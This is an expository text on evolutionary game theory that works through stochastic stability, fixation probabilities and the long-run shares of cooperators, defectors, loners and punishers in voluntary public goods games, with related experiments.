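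In the game with increasing returns, whose unstable point is at 28% cooperators, suppose that in every period all players choose their best reply to the previous period's choices. A player who faces m cooperators among the other 99 gains m/27.5 − 1 by contributing, so contributing is the best reply to 28 or more cooperators. It takes 28 simultaneous mistakes to move the population from universal defection to universal cooperation, because the other 72 players then do best to contribute. The reverse move takes 73. Cooperation is stochastically stable, since $\varepsilon^{73}$ is negligible beside $\varepsilon^{28}$.

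A population of defectors makes 28 or more mistakes in one period about once in 2.9 million periods if each player errs 10% of the time, and about once in 4 × 10³¹ periods if each errs 1% of the time. Among imitators, a single cooperating mutant can take over without 28 simultaneous mistakes, because others sometimes copy it by chance. At w = 0.1, one succeeds after about 175 such mutants have appeared, on average.

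The pattern of who meets whom can also shorten the wait for best-reply players. Fudenberg and Imhof apply a general form of their theorem to a model by Glenn Ellison, in which players sit in a ring and play only with their two nearest neighbours. The risk-dominant strategy is a player's best reply whenever at least one neighbour uses it. A single mistake can therefore spread it around the whole ring, while a single mistake away from it dies out. The matrix has a jump only towards the risk-dominant strategy, which gets the whole long-run share, as in Ellison's analysis.

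### When the two methods agree

Both methods favour cooperation in the game with increasing returns. In a large population, they give the same result for two strategies if the payoff gap between the strategies is linear in the share of cooperators and players imitate by the Fermi rule. Both then favour cooperation when the unstable point lies below one half.

In group games, the payoff gap between two strategies often curves as their frequencies change, and the methods can then give different answers. In the previous section's repeated game between reciprocators and defectors, with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and three rounds, reciprocators earn up to 0.4 less than defectors when rare and up to 3.6 more when common. The unstable point is at 56% reciprocators.

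| Population of 100 | Increasing returns | Reciprocators, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave defection | 28 | 58 |
| Mistakes needed to leave cooperation | 73 | 43 |
| Favoured by counting mistakes | Cooperation | Defection |
| $\rho_C/\rho_D$ at w = 0.1 | 1,300 | 30 |
| Favoured by fixation probabilities | Cooperation | Cooperation |

Counting the mistakes needed to cross a barrier measures its width. Fixation probabilities also depend on its depth, meaning how much the mutants lose at each point along the way. Reciprocators face a wide, shallow barrier, while defectors invading them face a narrow, deep one. Which method is right depends on whether people make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose them more. If all mistakes are equally likely, only the width matters.

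Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, connected the two approaches for two-player games. In a large population, the probability of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with N, and the rate at which it falls,

$$K_{ij} = -\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{\ln\rho_{ij}}{N},$$

works like a cost of moving from i to j. Under the Fermi rule this cost is w times the area of the barrier. The same calculation for the game with increasing returns gives 0.14w for the move to cooperation and 0.94w for the move back. The analyst then draws arrows between the uniform populations so that every other one leads, directly or through intermediate stops, to a chosen strategy i, and adds up the costs of the arrows. These are the same routes as the products in the formulas for three strategies. If one strategy can be reached at a lower total cost than any other, its share approaches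 100%. Economists had used such diagrams with the number of mistakes as the cost.

### Which limit comes first

Fudenberg and Imhof let the mutation rate fall to zero first and then let the population grow, and they point out that the opposite order can give a different result. For example, the game with diminishing returns from the previous section has a stable mixture of 40% cooperators. But for N = 100, the ratio $\rho_D/\rho_C$ is $e^{23w}$, so at w = 1 the rare-mutation chain puts almost all of the long-run share on defection.

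If the mutation rate stays fixed and small while the population grows, the rare-mutation chain eventually stops applying. Selection pushes the population back towards 40% whenever it strays, so the time it takes to drift to either end by chance grows exponentially with N. Once N is large enough, new mutants arrive long before that happens and the population stays mixed, whereas the chain assumes that the population returns to a single strategy before the next mutation.

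The effect of population size can also depend on the length of the game. The 2008 paper applies the method to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. For any finite number of rounds, the share of always defect approaches 100% as the population grows. With infinitely many rounds, if win-stay, lose-shift can resist defectors, the shares are two thirds for tit-for-tat and one third for win-stay, lose-shift.

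Tit-for-tat's two-thirds share comes from how the population moves between strategies. All three cooperative strategies earn the same against one another, so each replaces another only by drift, with probability 1/N. Defectors quickly replace unconditional cooperators, and in an infinite game tit-for-tat then replaces defectors fairly easily. A population that leaves win-stay, lose-shift therefore ends up at tit-for-tat, either directly or through unconditional cooperation and then defection. A population that leaves tit-for-tat reaches win-stay, lose-shift only half the time and otherwise returns through defection, so it spends twice as long at tit-for-tat as at win-stay, lose-shift.

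These shares also hold approximately for a finite game if the population is neither too small nor too large and the game lasts long enough to narrow the barrier that tit-for-tat has to cross.

### Teams that need a minimum number of contributors

David Myatt and Chris Wallace's *Evolution in Teams* (2003) uses mistake counting to study when volunteers manage to provide a public good. Everyone in the population receives a benefit B if at least m players contribute, and each contributor bears a cost c. In equilibrium, either nobody contributes or exactly m players do. At each step, one randomly chosen player plays its best reply, but its cost and net benefit vary randomly around their averages, so it occasionally makes a choice that would be a mistake at the average values.

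A single contributor who quits can bring down a team, while m − 1 players have to contribute against their own interest before the next one has a reason to join. If all mistakes were equally likely, any team of more than two would fail in the long run. In this model, however, a mistake is rarer the more it costs. If costs and net benefits vary equally, teams succeed in the limit of very little noise when

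$$(B-c)^2 > (m-1)\,c^2.$$

A team of ten with c = 1 needs a benefit above 4. This threshold is independent of the number of players only in the limit. Myatt and Wallace computed the long-run distribution for B = 3, c = 1, m = 10 and a variance of 0.3. With 20 players there is almost never a team, as the condition predicts. With 50 players there usually is one, because random variation keeps one or two people contributing at any moment, so fewer others have to join to reach ten.

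The published version of *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel* (2008) fully characterizes long-run play and finds that success also depends on the correlation between players' costs and how much they value the good. The "bad apple" is a player with unusually high costs, whose mere presence can destabilize a successful team. This is a reason to limit the pool of possible contributors. The working paper gives open-source software teams as an application.

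The 2003 paper attributes the effect to a high-cost member quitting more readily. It reports a simulation with B = 4, c = 1 and m = 5 in which adding a seventh player with a cost of 2 turns success into failure when there is little noise. Counting steps does not support a reversal at these values. The high-cost player first has to join by mistake, a step of difficulty 2² = 4. An ordinary member then leaves, and the high-cost player can quit, which adds (4 − 2)² = 4. The total of 8 is a little below the 9 for an ordinary member who quits, but still well above the 4 needed to form a team. The effect does appear for other values, such as B = 5 and m = 15, where the difficulty of breaking up a team falls from 16 to 13, below the 14 needed to form one.

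### Three or more strategies at once

The rare-mutation chain uses only contests between two strategies. Three or more strategies can be present together if mutations are more frequent or the population starts with several, and the formula for fixation probabilities then no longer applies. With three strategies, the population moves on a triangular grid, where each interior point has six neighbours, instead of along a line.

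Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, gave the equations for three strategies. The chance that strategy A takes over from a given mixture is a weighted average of the chances from the six neighbouring mixtures. On the edges of the triangle at most two strategies remain, so the two-strategy formula gives the values. Each mixture inside the triangle has one unknown, which makes (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 unknowns, or 4,851 for N = 100. With four strategies and the same N, 156,849 of the 176,851 states contain all four. Ferreira and Neves proved that the system for three strategies always has exactly one solution. An average cannot be higher or lower than all of the numbers it averages, so the highest and lowest values must lie on the edges, and two different solutions cannot have the same edge values.

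They also found bounds on the fixation probability that don't require a large system. The method tracks only the number of A players. At each number, it uses the mixture of the other strategies that makes an increase in A players least likely and a decrease most likely. This gives a two-strategy process whose fixation probability is a lower bound. The opposite choice gives an upper bound. The general recipe works for populations that are large enough.

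Suppose that three strategies have constant fitness 1.1, 1.05 and 1, and that 10 of 100 individuals use the fittest. That strategy would take over with probability 0.38 if all the other individuals had fitness 1.05, and 0.61 if they all had fitness 1. These two values bound the probability for any mixture of the other two strategies. In games, such bounds are most informative for a strategy that is the strict best reply to itself and already close to taking over, and much less informative for one that selection drives out when it is common. Ferreira and Neves applied them to a three-strategy model of cooperation and concluded that, in large populations, cooperators are almost certain to take over from a wide range of starting mixtures.

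*Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) gives an explicit method for weak selection. It starts from the neutral case, in which a type's chance of taking over equals its initial share $x_i$, and calculates the first correction, assuming a population large enough for shares to vary continuously. If payoffs are polynomials in the shares, the correction is a polynomial too, and its coefficients follow from a small linear system. With $M$ types and payoffs in which no share has a power above $d$, there are at most $(d+2)^{M-1}$ coefficients for each type, whatever the size of the population. For four strategies, the limit is 27 if payoffs are linear in the shares, and 216 if they contain fourth powers, as they can in groups of five.

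When each type has a constant fitness $1+s_i$, the result is

$$\phi_i = x_i + \frac{N x_i}{2}\left(s_i-\bar s\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$ in the initial population. For a single mutant among residents of one other type, this is the weak-selection formula of the previous section. If four types start with 25 individuals each and have $s_i$ of 0.01, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.01, their chances of taking over are 37.5%, 31.25%, 18.75% and 12.5%. Simulations with 100 individuals and four types agreed closely with the formula, even somewhat beyond the range of $s_i$ for which Braga and colleagues derived it.

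A type has a better than neutral chance of taking over if its fitness exceeds the initial average, so it can benefit from the presence of a third type that is even weaker. The effect is less obvious when types interact. Braga and colleagues consider two types that raise each other's fitness equally in competition with a third. Compared with a type that does not interact, the partner raises the first type's chance of taking over if the first type starts below half of the population. It lowers that chance if the first type starts above half, because the partner is then its main competitor.

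## Worked case: voluntary contributions and punishment

Punishing free riders is an obvious remedy for the public goods problem, and many people in laboratory experiments pay to do it. But a player who contributes without punishing benefits from the fines without bearing the cost of imposing them. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and it is hard to see how it could spread from a single punisher. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) proposed that punishers can take over if players are free to stay out of the game. Their model uses every step of the method described so far, and most of the arithmetic fits on one page.

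### Four strategies

The model draws n players at random from a population of N, and each can join a public goods game or decline. Loners decline and receive a fixed payoff σ. Cooperators and defectors play as before. A punisher contributes c, then spends γ on each defector in the group to impose a fine of β.

Suppose that S players take part, of whom m contribute, $k_P$ are punishers and $k_D$ are defectors. The payoffs are

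$$\pi_L = \sigma,\qquad \pi_C = \frac{rcm}{S}-c,\qquad \pi_D = \frac{rcm}{S}-\beta k_P,\qquad \pi_P = \frac{rcm}{S}-c-\gamma k_D.$$

Only the S participants share the pool, not all n players drawn, so each contributor gets more back when others stay away. A player who finds no partners receives σ, as a loner does. The loner's income lies between 0, which everyone earns in a group of defectors, and (r − 1)c, which everyone earns in a group of contributors. Whether a player earns more by joining therefore depends on what the other participants do.

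Hauert and colleagues set N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3. The population follows a Moran process with linear fitness and w = 0.249.

### What the replicator equation predicts

Christoph Hauert and three co-authors had analysed the game without punishers in 2002. If z is the share of loners in a very large population, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is

$$c\left[\frac{r}{n}\,\frac{1-z^n}{1-z}-1-(r-1)z^{n-1}\right],$$

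which does not depend on how many of the participants cooperate. With n = 5 and r = 3 the difference is negative while fewer than 46% of players are loners, and positive above that. When most players stay out, the few games that take place are small, and in a group of two a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor. This works whenever r is greater than 2.

The three strategies therefore cycle. Defectors spread among cooperators, loners do better than defectors, and cooperators do better than loners once loners are common. The replicator equation gives closed orbits around a rest point at which all three types earn σ. At this point, cooperators make up a share σ/((r − 1)c) of the participants, which is one half in this example, and the population has 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. The average payoff over a full cycle is also σ. Huhh points out that the option to stay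 out sustains cooperation without making anyone better off than a loner.

When punishers replace the loners, fines deter a rare defector among punishers if (n − 1)β is greater than c(1 − r/n), which here means a fine above 0.1. But a population of defectors is also safe from punishers, because a lone punisher in a group with four defectors contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and spends 1.2 on fining the defectors, for a payoff of −1.6.

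Deterministic analysis of all four strategies gives no clear answer. James Fowler argued in 2005 that punishers would win. In his model, a single cooperator could play the public goods game alone, and punishers could fine cooperators for failing to punish even when no defector was present to reveal the failure. In *Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) built a model with explicit payoffs for each group and found two possible long-run outcomes, depending on the starting mix of strategies.

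Hauert and colleagues call the corrected dynamics structurally unstable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the equations can change the kind of outcome they predict. One source of this instability is that, without defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so the replicator equation leaves every mixture of the two unchanged. If punishers earned even slightly less, all these mixtures would move towards cooperation, and then defection. In a finite population, chance moves the mixture, and there is a definite probability that it ends at each extreme, all cooperators or all punishers.

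### The fixation probabilities

Twelve takeovers are possible among four strategies, but only six have a probability worth counting.

When a single loner invades a population of defectors, the defectors earn 0 and have fitness 0.751, while the loner earns 1 and has fitness 1. The ratio of defector to loner fitness is the same at almost every mixture, so the geometric series gives a fixation probability of 1 − 0.751 = 0.249.

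A defector earns 0.424 more than a cooperator at every mixture. The first defector in a population of cooperators has fitness 1.349 against their 1.243, a cooperator-to-defector ratio of 0.922. If this ratio stayed constant, the defector would take over with probability 0.078. Because payoffs fall as defectors spread, the same gap of 0.424 gives them a larger relative advantage, and the full sum gives 0.082.

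*Cooperator or punisher into loners.* A single contributor has no partner and earns 1, the same as the loners. Two contributors are in the same group with probability 4/99, and each then earns 2. The contributors' advantage grows slowly with their number. The sum in the denominator is 14.9, so the fixation probability is 0.067. It is the same for cooperators and punishers because there are no defectors to punish.

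When a single cooperator appears among punishers, or a single punisher among cooperators, nobody defects, so nobody pays or imposes fines, and both types earn 2. The fixation probability in each case is therefore the neutral 1/N = 0.01.

In the other six takeovers, a mutant must spread while earning much less than the residents. A lone cooperator among defectors, for example, takes over about twice in a million attempts.

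### From probabilities to long-run shares

When mutations are rare, the population in the long run enters each of the four uniform states as often as it leaves. Mutants of the three absent types are equally likely, so the factor 1/3 cancels. With the rounded values that Hauert and colleagues publish, the balance for defectors, loners and punishers is

$$\begin{aligned}
0.25\,\lambda_D &= 0.08\,\lambda_C,\\
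(0.07+0.07)\,\lambda_L &= 0.25\,\lambda_D,\\
0.01\,\lambda_P &= 0.01\,\lambda_C+0.07\,\lambda_L.
\end{aligned}$$

With $\lambda_C$ set to 1, the first line gives $\lambda_D$ = 0.32, the second $\lambda_L$ = 0.57 and the third $\lambda_P$ = 5. Dividing each value by the total of 6.89 gives 73% punishers, 15% cooperators, 8% loners and 5% defectors. The unrounded probabilities give the published shares of 72%, 14%, 9% and 5%.

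Punishers owe their large share to the time it takes to displace them:

| Population now | Mutants that can take over, with probability | Mutants needed on average before one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Loner 0.25 | 12 |
| Loners | Cooperator 0.07, punisher 0.07 | 21 |
| Cooperators | Defector 0.08, punisher 0.01 | 33 |
| Punishers | Cooperator 0.01 | 300 |

Loners soon replace a population of defectors, and cooperators and punishers are then equally likely to replace the loners. If cooperators take over, defectors usually replace them and the cycle begins again. If punishers take over, selection favours no other strategy, so defectors can return only after cooperators have replaced the punishers by neutral drift.

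Combining the three balance equations gives a compact result. Writing $\rho_{CD}$ for the probability that a defector takes over a population of cooperators,

$$\frac{\lambda_P}{\lambda_C} = 1+\frac{N\rho_{CD}}{2}.$$

The ratio does not depend on the loner's income, which affects only how long the population spends as defectors or loners. It grows with N, since drift takes longer to replace the resident strategy in a larger population. With N = 1,000 and everything else unchanged, the punishers' share is about 93%.

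If participation is compulsory, the loner's row drops out of the table, and only rare events omitted from the calculation can displace defectors. Hauert and colleagues report 100% defectors. Fines would still protect a population of punishers, but cooperators replace punishers by drift, defectors then replace the cooperators, and in this calculation the population does not return to punishers.

These results assume rare mutations, but in simulations Hauert and colleagues found that the predictions still held when the mutation rate was about 1/N. As the chain implies, punishers dominated the simulated populations for long periods, occasionally collapsed after cooperators had drifted in, and returned after a few turns of the cycle.

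### Strong selection

With linear fitness, w must stay below 0.38 in this game. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) instead uses the Fermi rule, in the limit where players always copy a higher earner and never a lower one. It also divides each contribution among the other participants only, but in this limit the result depends only on which of two types earns more.

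The fixation probabilities then become simple fractions. A defector always takes over cooperators, and a loner always takes over defectors. A lone contributor among loners earns the same as they do, so the next change is equally likely to remove it or to add a second contributor. After that, contributors earn more and always win, which makes the probability 1/2. Between cooperators and punishers it is still 1/N. The balance becomes

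$$\lambda_D=\lambda_C,\qquad \lambda_L=\lambda_D,\qquad \frac{\lambda_P}{N}=\frac{\lambda_C}{N}+\frac{\lambda_L}{2}.$$

If the first three shares are each 1, the share of punishers is 1 + N/2, and the total is (N + 8)/2. Therefore

$$\lambda_P=\frac{N+2}{N+8},\qquad \lambda_C=\lambda_D=\lambda_L=\frac{2}{N+8}.$$

For N = 100, the population consists of punishers 94.4% of the time and of each other type 1.9% of the time. Without punishers, the same reasoning gives cooperators and defectors a quarter of the time each and loners half, because a population of loners takes twice as long to be replaced. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also found that strong selection favours punishers in a Moran process with exponential fitness, provided all mutations are equally likely.

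### How much depends on the payoffs

The first four rows below are the results of Hauert and colleagues. The last three repeat the calculation with one or two payoffs changed.

| Long-run share, % | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary game with punishers | 14 | 5 | 9 | 72 |
| Compulsory game with punishers | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| Voluntary game without punishers | 39 | 13 | 48 | – |
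| Punishers also fine loners | 24 | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| Loner's income σ = 0.1 | 11 | 28 | 4 | 57 |
| Fine and cost of fining both 0.15 | 20 | 11 | 20 | 50 |
| Both of these changes | 12 | 50 | 8 | 30 |

Without punishers, cooperators are three times as common as defectors in the finite population, whereas the two are equally common at the rest point of the replicator equation. The finite population spends longer with cooperators because it takes more attempts for a defector to displace them than for a loner to displace defectors. Its average payoff is also higher than at the rest point, 1.26 instead of 1. Adding punishers raises it to 1.81, out of a possible 2.

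Fining loners backfires because a single punisher among loners then loses 1.2 in payoff by fining the four others in its group, which reduces its chance of taking over from 0.07 to 0.005. The fines do make punishers harder to replace once they are established. Fining cooperators who fail to punish has little effect, because their failure shows only in groups that also contain a defector, and cooperators, defectors and punishers are seldom present together when mutations are rare.

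When loners earn little, the population takes longer to leave defection. At σ = 0.1, a loner takes over from defectors with probability 0.03 instead of 0.25. A low fine makes it possible for defectors to replace punishers. With β = γ = 0.15, a single defector still earns less than the punishers around it, but defectors earn more than punishers once about 15 of the 100 players defect. Defectors can reach that number by chance, and a single defector takes over with probability 0.02, twice the neutral value. Huhh reports the same two effects and concludes that they destroy cooperation, but in this calculation punishers remain the most common type unless the loners' income and the fine are both low.

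Quan, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic evolutionary voluntary public goods game with punishment…*, found more varied outcomes with a different process, in which players switch to strategies with higher payoffs at a rate proportional to the gain and occasionally switch at random. The population was 20 and the groups had four players. Punishers fined a defector only one time in ten, and each fine of 1 cost the punisher 0.3. When the loner's income was small, the population settled on defection if r was large and on staying out if r was small. Contributors prevailed with high probability only if r was large and the loner's income was not too small.

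### Paying for punishment in advance

The punishers in the previous sections act individually after the game, a practice called peer punishment. Sigmund and colleagues compare it with pool punishment, in which players pay a fee G into a fund before the game, much as citizens pay for a police force. Each defector then pays a fine proportional to the number of group members who paid the fee.

A pool punisher pays the fee even when there is nobody to punish. Cooperators don't pay it, so they earn more and, in the limit of strong selection, always replace pool punishers. The rest of the cycle stays the same, and loners are still replaced by cooperators or pool punishers with equal probability. The resulting shares are 2/7 each for cooperators, defectors and loners, and 1/7 for pool punishers.

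The result changes if the fund also fines cooperators who did not pay the fee. These second-order free riders are visible even when everyone contributes to the public good, because punishers pay the fee first. No mutant can displace pool punishers, and their long-run share is 100%. They must still earn more than loners after paying the fee, so G must be below (r − 1)c − σ. In a compulsory game, defectors take over with or without fines for second-order free riders.

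If peer and pool punishers compete in the same population, the outcome again depends on these extra fines. Without them, peer punishers have a share of (3N + 6)/(3N + 23), or 95% for N = 100, and pool punishers have 0.3%. With them, pool punishers have a share of 100%, but they earn less than peer punishers would. With the values that Sigmund and colleagues use in their simulations, r = 3, c = 1 and G = 0.7, a population of pool punishers earns 1.3 per player, compared with 2 for a population of peer punishers. The model does not cover how a group would set up a punishment fund or who would supervise it.

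Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, ran an experiment with both peer punishment and a punishment fund. Players moved to the fund when it also fined those who had not paid into it. Otherwise peer punishment prevailed.

### Punishers who do not always contribute

Huhh changes the order of play so that players first announce whether they will punish, and everyone learns how many will before deciding whether to contribute. An opportunistic punisher contributes with probability κk/n, where k is the number of announced punishers in the group, including itself, and κ measures its responsiveness. It always fines defectors, including other punishers who don't contribute.

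With κ = 0.8, n = 5, r = 3, a fine of 0.15 and a cost of 0.07, a lone opportunist among four cooperators contributes only 16% of the time and earns 2.34 on average, while the cooperators in a population without punishers earn 2. Selection therefore moves the population from cooperation to punishment, whereas ordinary punishers can replace cooperators only by drift. In a group of five opportunists, each contributes 80% of the time and earns 1.42, while a defector who joins four opportunists earns 0.94.

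With these fines and a loner's income of 0.1, Huhh finds that opportunists sustain cooperation where ordinary punishers fail. When κ is above about 0.88, opportunists take over from defectors even without loners, which punishers who make random mistakes do not. The threshold is uncertain because the payoff formulas in Huhh's appendix leave out the factor r for groups of opportunists and defectors. The model also assumes that players always carry out the punishment they announce.

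*Sanctions as honest signals* combines opportunism with pool punishment. Payments into a fund before the game are a signal that players cannot fake, so opportunists can contribute when there is a fund and defect when there is not. In this model, opportunists and pool punishers form a stable mixture that evolution can reach from any uniform population.

### Absence by chance

Loners choose to stay away, but Ginsberg and Fu (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, study players who miss the game for reasons unrelated to their strategy, such as illness or a flooded road. The only strategies are cooperation and defection. Each selected player is absent with probability a and then receives σ.

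Both types are absent equally often, so σ cancels from the payoff gap, which again does not depend on how many players cooperate. The formulas for a constant gap therefore apply, and cooperation is both advantageous and favoured if r exceeds a single threshold. This falls from n(N − 1)/(N − n) when nobody is absent towards 2(N − 1)/(N − 2) when almost everybody is. For N = 100 and n = 5:

| Probability of absence a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
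|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r must exceed | 5.21 | 4.15 | 3.27 | 2.67 | 2.28 |
| Threshold for a compulsory game with the same average group size | 5.21 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

With r = 3, cooperation wins if players sit out the game at least 48% of the time. At a = 0.6 and w = 0.1 under the Fermi rule, a lone cooperator takes over the population with probability 0.012, compared with 0.0006 when everyone always takes part.

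The thresholds in the second row are higher than those in the third because group size varies. With a = 0.6, the average group has two participants, but a player who takes part is joined by 1.6 other participants on average, for a group of 2.6. Large groups contain more players, so a randomly chosen participant is more likely to be in one.

Random absence helps cooperators only when it is frequent. In the voluntary game, players opt out when there are many defectors, so small groups form when cooperators need them.

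### A laboratory test of voluntary participation

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners. They had 280 first-semester biology students play anonymously for 57 rounds in 20 groups of 14. In each round a computer drew six players from each group. These six first decided whether to join the game or take €1.25, and those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25. The computer multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided them among the players who had joined. A screen showed everyone the results.

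For the first seven rounds, the screen showed false results that made one strategy appear the most common: staying out in six groups, cooperation in eight and defection in six. The theory predicts that players will then switch to the strategy that does best against the one they have seen. In round eight, the predicted strategy was the most frequent in all three cases. The screen showed the real results for the remaining 50 rounds, and when the most common strategy changed, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the other.

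The formulas for the rest point, applied to n = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = c, predict 42% loners and cooperation by 38% of the participants. Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, gives the full figures:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Players who stay out | 42% | 33% |
| Participants who cooperate | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |

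The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the predictions are close for a theory with no adjustable parameters. Cooperation usually fades in repeated public goods experiments, but it did not in this study. The study had no groups with compulsory participation, so this comparison relies on other experiments.

The round-eight result is the strongest evidence because the experimenters chose the starting condition. Semmann also graphs the cycles, with each group's data starting at the round when one strategy peaked. That strategy was bound to decline afterwards, so only the order in which the other two rose is informative.

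The experiment supports the payoff structure behind the cycle more than the process that the models assume, because students who worked out their best reply to what the screen showed would have moved in the same direction as students who imitated successful players. All three strategies were present throughout, at about a third each, so the groups never became uniform. The averages can therefore be compared with the rest point of the replicator equation, but not with the long-run shares of the rare-mutation chain.

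The students also could not punish one another, so the experiment did not test whether the freedom to stay out lets punishers take over, or whether they then persist until neutral drift removes them. Hauert and colleagues cite a related experiment in which players could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without. Most came to prefer the game with punishment, usually after a few rounds of avoiding it.

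## How results depend on the strategies and mutations assumed

In the voluntary game of the previous section, punishers make up 72% of the population on average over the long run, and cooperators and punishers, who both contribute, together make up 86%. Hauert and his co-authors obtained these figures by assuming that there are four strategies, that all mutations between them are equally likely, and that mutations are very rare. The public goods game does not require any of these assumptions, and changing any one of them can mean that punishers are no longer the most common strategy.

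### Who may punish whom

In the four-strategy model, only contributors punish, and they fine only defectors. Real players sometimes fine contributors too, which experimenters call antisocial punishment. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) reanalysed data from a public goods experiment run in 16 cities. In five of them, there was no significant difference in the first round between how often players fined people who gave less than they did and how often they fined people who gave as much or more. Nobody had been fined before that round, so retaliation cannot explain the fines on people who gave as much or more.

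Rand and Nowak therefore separated punishing from contributing. Each player contributes, defects or stays out, and also decides whether to fine contributors, whether to fine defectors and whether to fine loners. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. They drew 100,000 sets of payoffs at random for a population of 100 with groups of five, and averaged the long-run shares from the rare-mutation chain:

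| Average long-run share, % | Contributors | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment (3 strategies) | 34 | 18 | 48 |
| Only contributors punish, and only defectors (4) | 87 | 6 | 8 |
| Anyone may punish anyone (24) | 34 | 30 | 37 |

With the full list, contributors had less than half of the long run in more than 98% of the draws.

In the four-strategy model, punishers block one step of the cycle from cooperators to defectors to loners by keeping defectors out. The full list of strategies includes ones that block the other steps too. Defectors who fine loners keep loners out, and loners who fine contributors keep contributors out. All three actions gain about equally, so the cycle continues, but more slowly.

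*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) attributes the collapse of cooperation to the loners. Someone who stays away from a group hunt may not know who contributed, and the hunters may be unable to punish someone who stayed away. If loners neither punish nor receive punishment, nine strategies remain: four kinds of contributor, four kinds of defector and one loner. With N = 100, n = 5, r = 3 and c, σ, the fine and the cost of fining all equal to 1, these nine strategies give the same level of cooperation as the original four under strong selection.

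The strong-selection calculation in the previous section shows why. Five of the nine strategies are new. Four of these fine their own kind and never take over the population. The fifth, a defector who fines contributors, only splits the defectors' share of the time with ordinary defectors, because loners replace both. Contributors keep a share of (N + 4)/(N + 8), or 96%.

With all 24 strategies, the twelve that fine their own kind again drop out, and each action comes in four versions. Two of them fine the type that would otherwise take over, which protects them, and two do not. Let a be the share of time that the population spends in the unprotected versions of an action, b the share in the protected ones, and F the rate at which the population moves from one action to the next. Half of the moves into an action lead to a protected version. After that only neutral drift adds or removes protection,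 so

$$\frac{2b}{N} = \frac{2a}{N}+\frac{F}{2}, \qquad b = a+\frac{NF}{4}.$$

Two kinds of defector are certain to take over from unprotected contributors, so a = F/2 for contributors. The same holds for defectors facing loners, so a = F/2 for defectors too. Contributors take over from unprotected loners half the time, so a = F for loners. Adding a and b and dividing by the total gives contributors and defectors a share of (N + 4)/(3N + 16) each, and loners a share of (N + 8)/(3N + 16).

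The same method covers the intermediate case, in which loners can fine others but nobody can fine them:

| Long-run share for N = 100, strong selection, % | Contributors | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners neither punish nor receive punishment (9 strategies) | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Loners punish but do not receive punishment (12) | 65 | 1 | 34 |
| Loners do both (24) | 33 | 33 | 34 |

Cooperation falls to about two thirds when loners can fend off contributors, and to one third when defectors can also fend off loners.

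Rand and Nowak offer some evidence that people who stay out are inclined to punish contributors. They recruited 196 people online for a voluntary game, followed by a compulsory game with punishment. The quarter who opted out of the first game spent about twice as much as the others on fining people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In a separate experiment with 73 people, those who opted out went on to contribute about 20 of their 40 cents in a compulsory game, against 31 for the rest. In the punishment experiment, though, everyone had to play the second game, so the punishers belonged to the groups they punished. The experiments do not test whether people who stay out of a group will pay to fine its members, and the collapse of cooperation depends on their doing so.

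Contributors can do better when fines are small. Among the draws in which contributors held more than 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 over all draws. Fines that small do little to protect contributors, defectors or loners, but contributors can do without that protection when r is large.

### Why the number of strategies matters

Without selection (w = 0), the population spends an equal share of time in each strategy in the long run. In the four-strategy model, contributors therefore make up the population half the time, and defectors and loners a quarter each. Weak selection changes these shares only slightly, so a model with more cooperative than uncooperative strategies produces a cooperative majority almost automatically.

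Listing the same behaviour as two strategies can change which behaviour is more common in the long run. In the linear game with N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the long-run share of cooperators is 40%. If cooperators are listed as two strategies with identical behaviour, half of the mutants in a population of cooperators are still cooperators, while every mutant in a population of defectors is a cooperator. The cooperators' share rises to 57%, making them more common than defectors. At w = 0.1, the same change raises their share only from 1.5% to 2.9%, so defectors remain far more common.

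The replicator equation eliminates any strategy that always earns less than some other strategy, so an analyst who uses it can drop such dominated strategies at the start. In a finite population they can still matter, because under weak selection the population spends a good deal of time playing them. Cooperation is dominated in the linear game, yet the population spends 40% of its time cooperating. During that time, a strategy that can take over from cooperators but not from defectors has a chance to spread.

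A punisher never earns more than a cooperator would in the same group, and earns less whenever the group contains a defector. In classical game theory such a strategy is weakly dominated, and analysts often delete it. But under strong selection, punishers make up 94% of the long-run distribution because only neutral drift can displace them, so deleting them here would remove the most common strategy.

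### Listing every strategy of a repeated game

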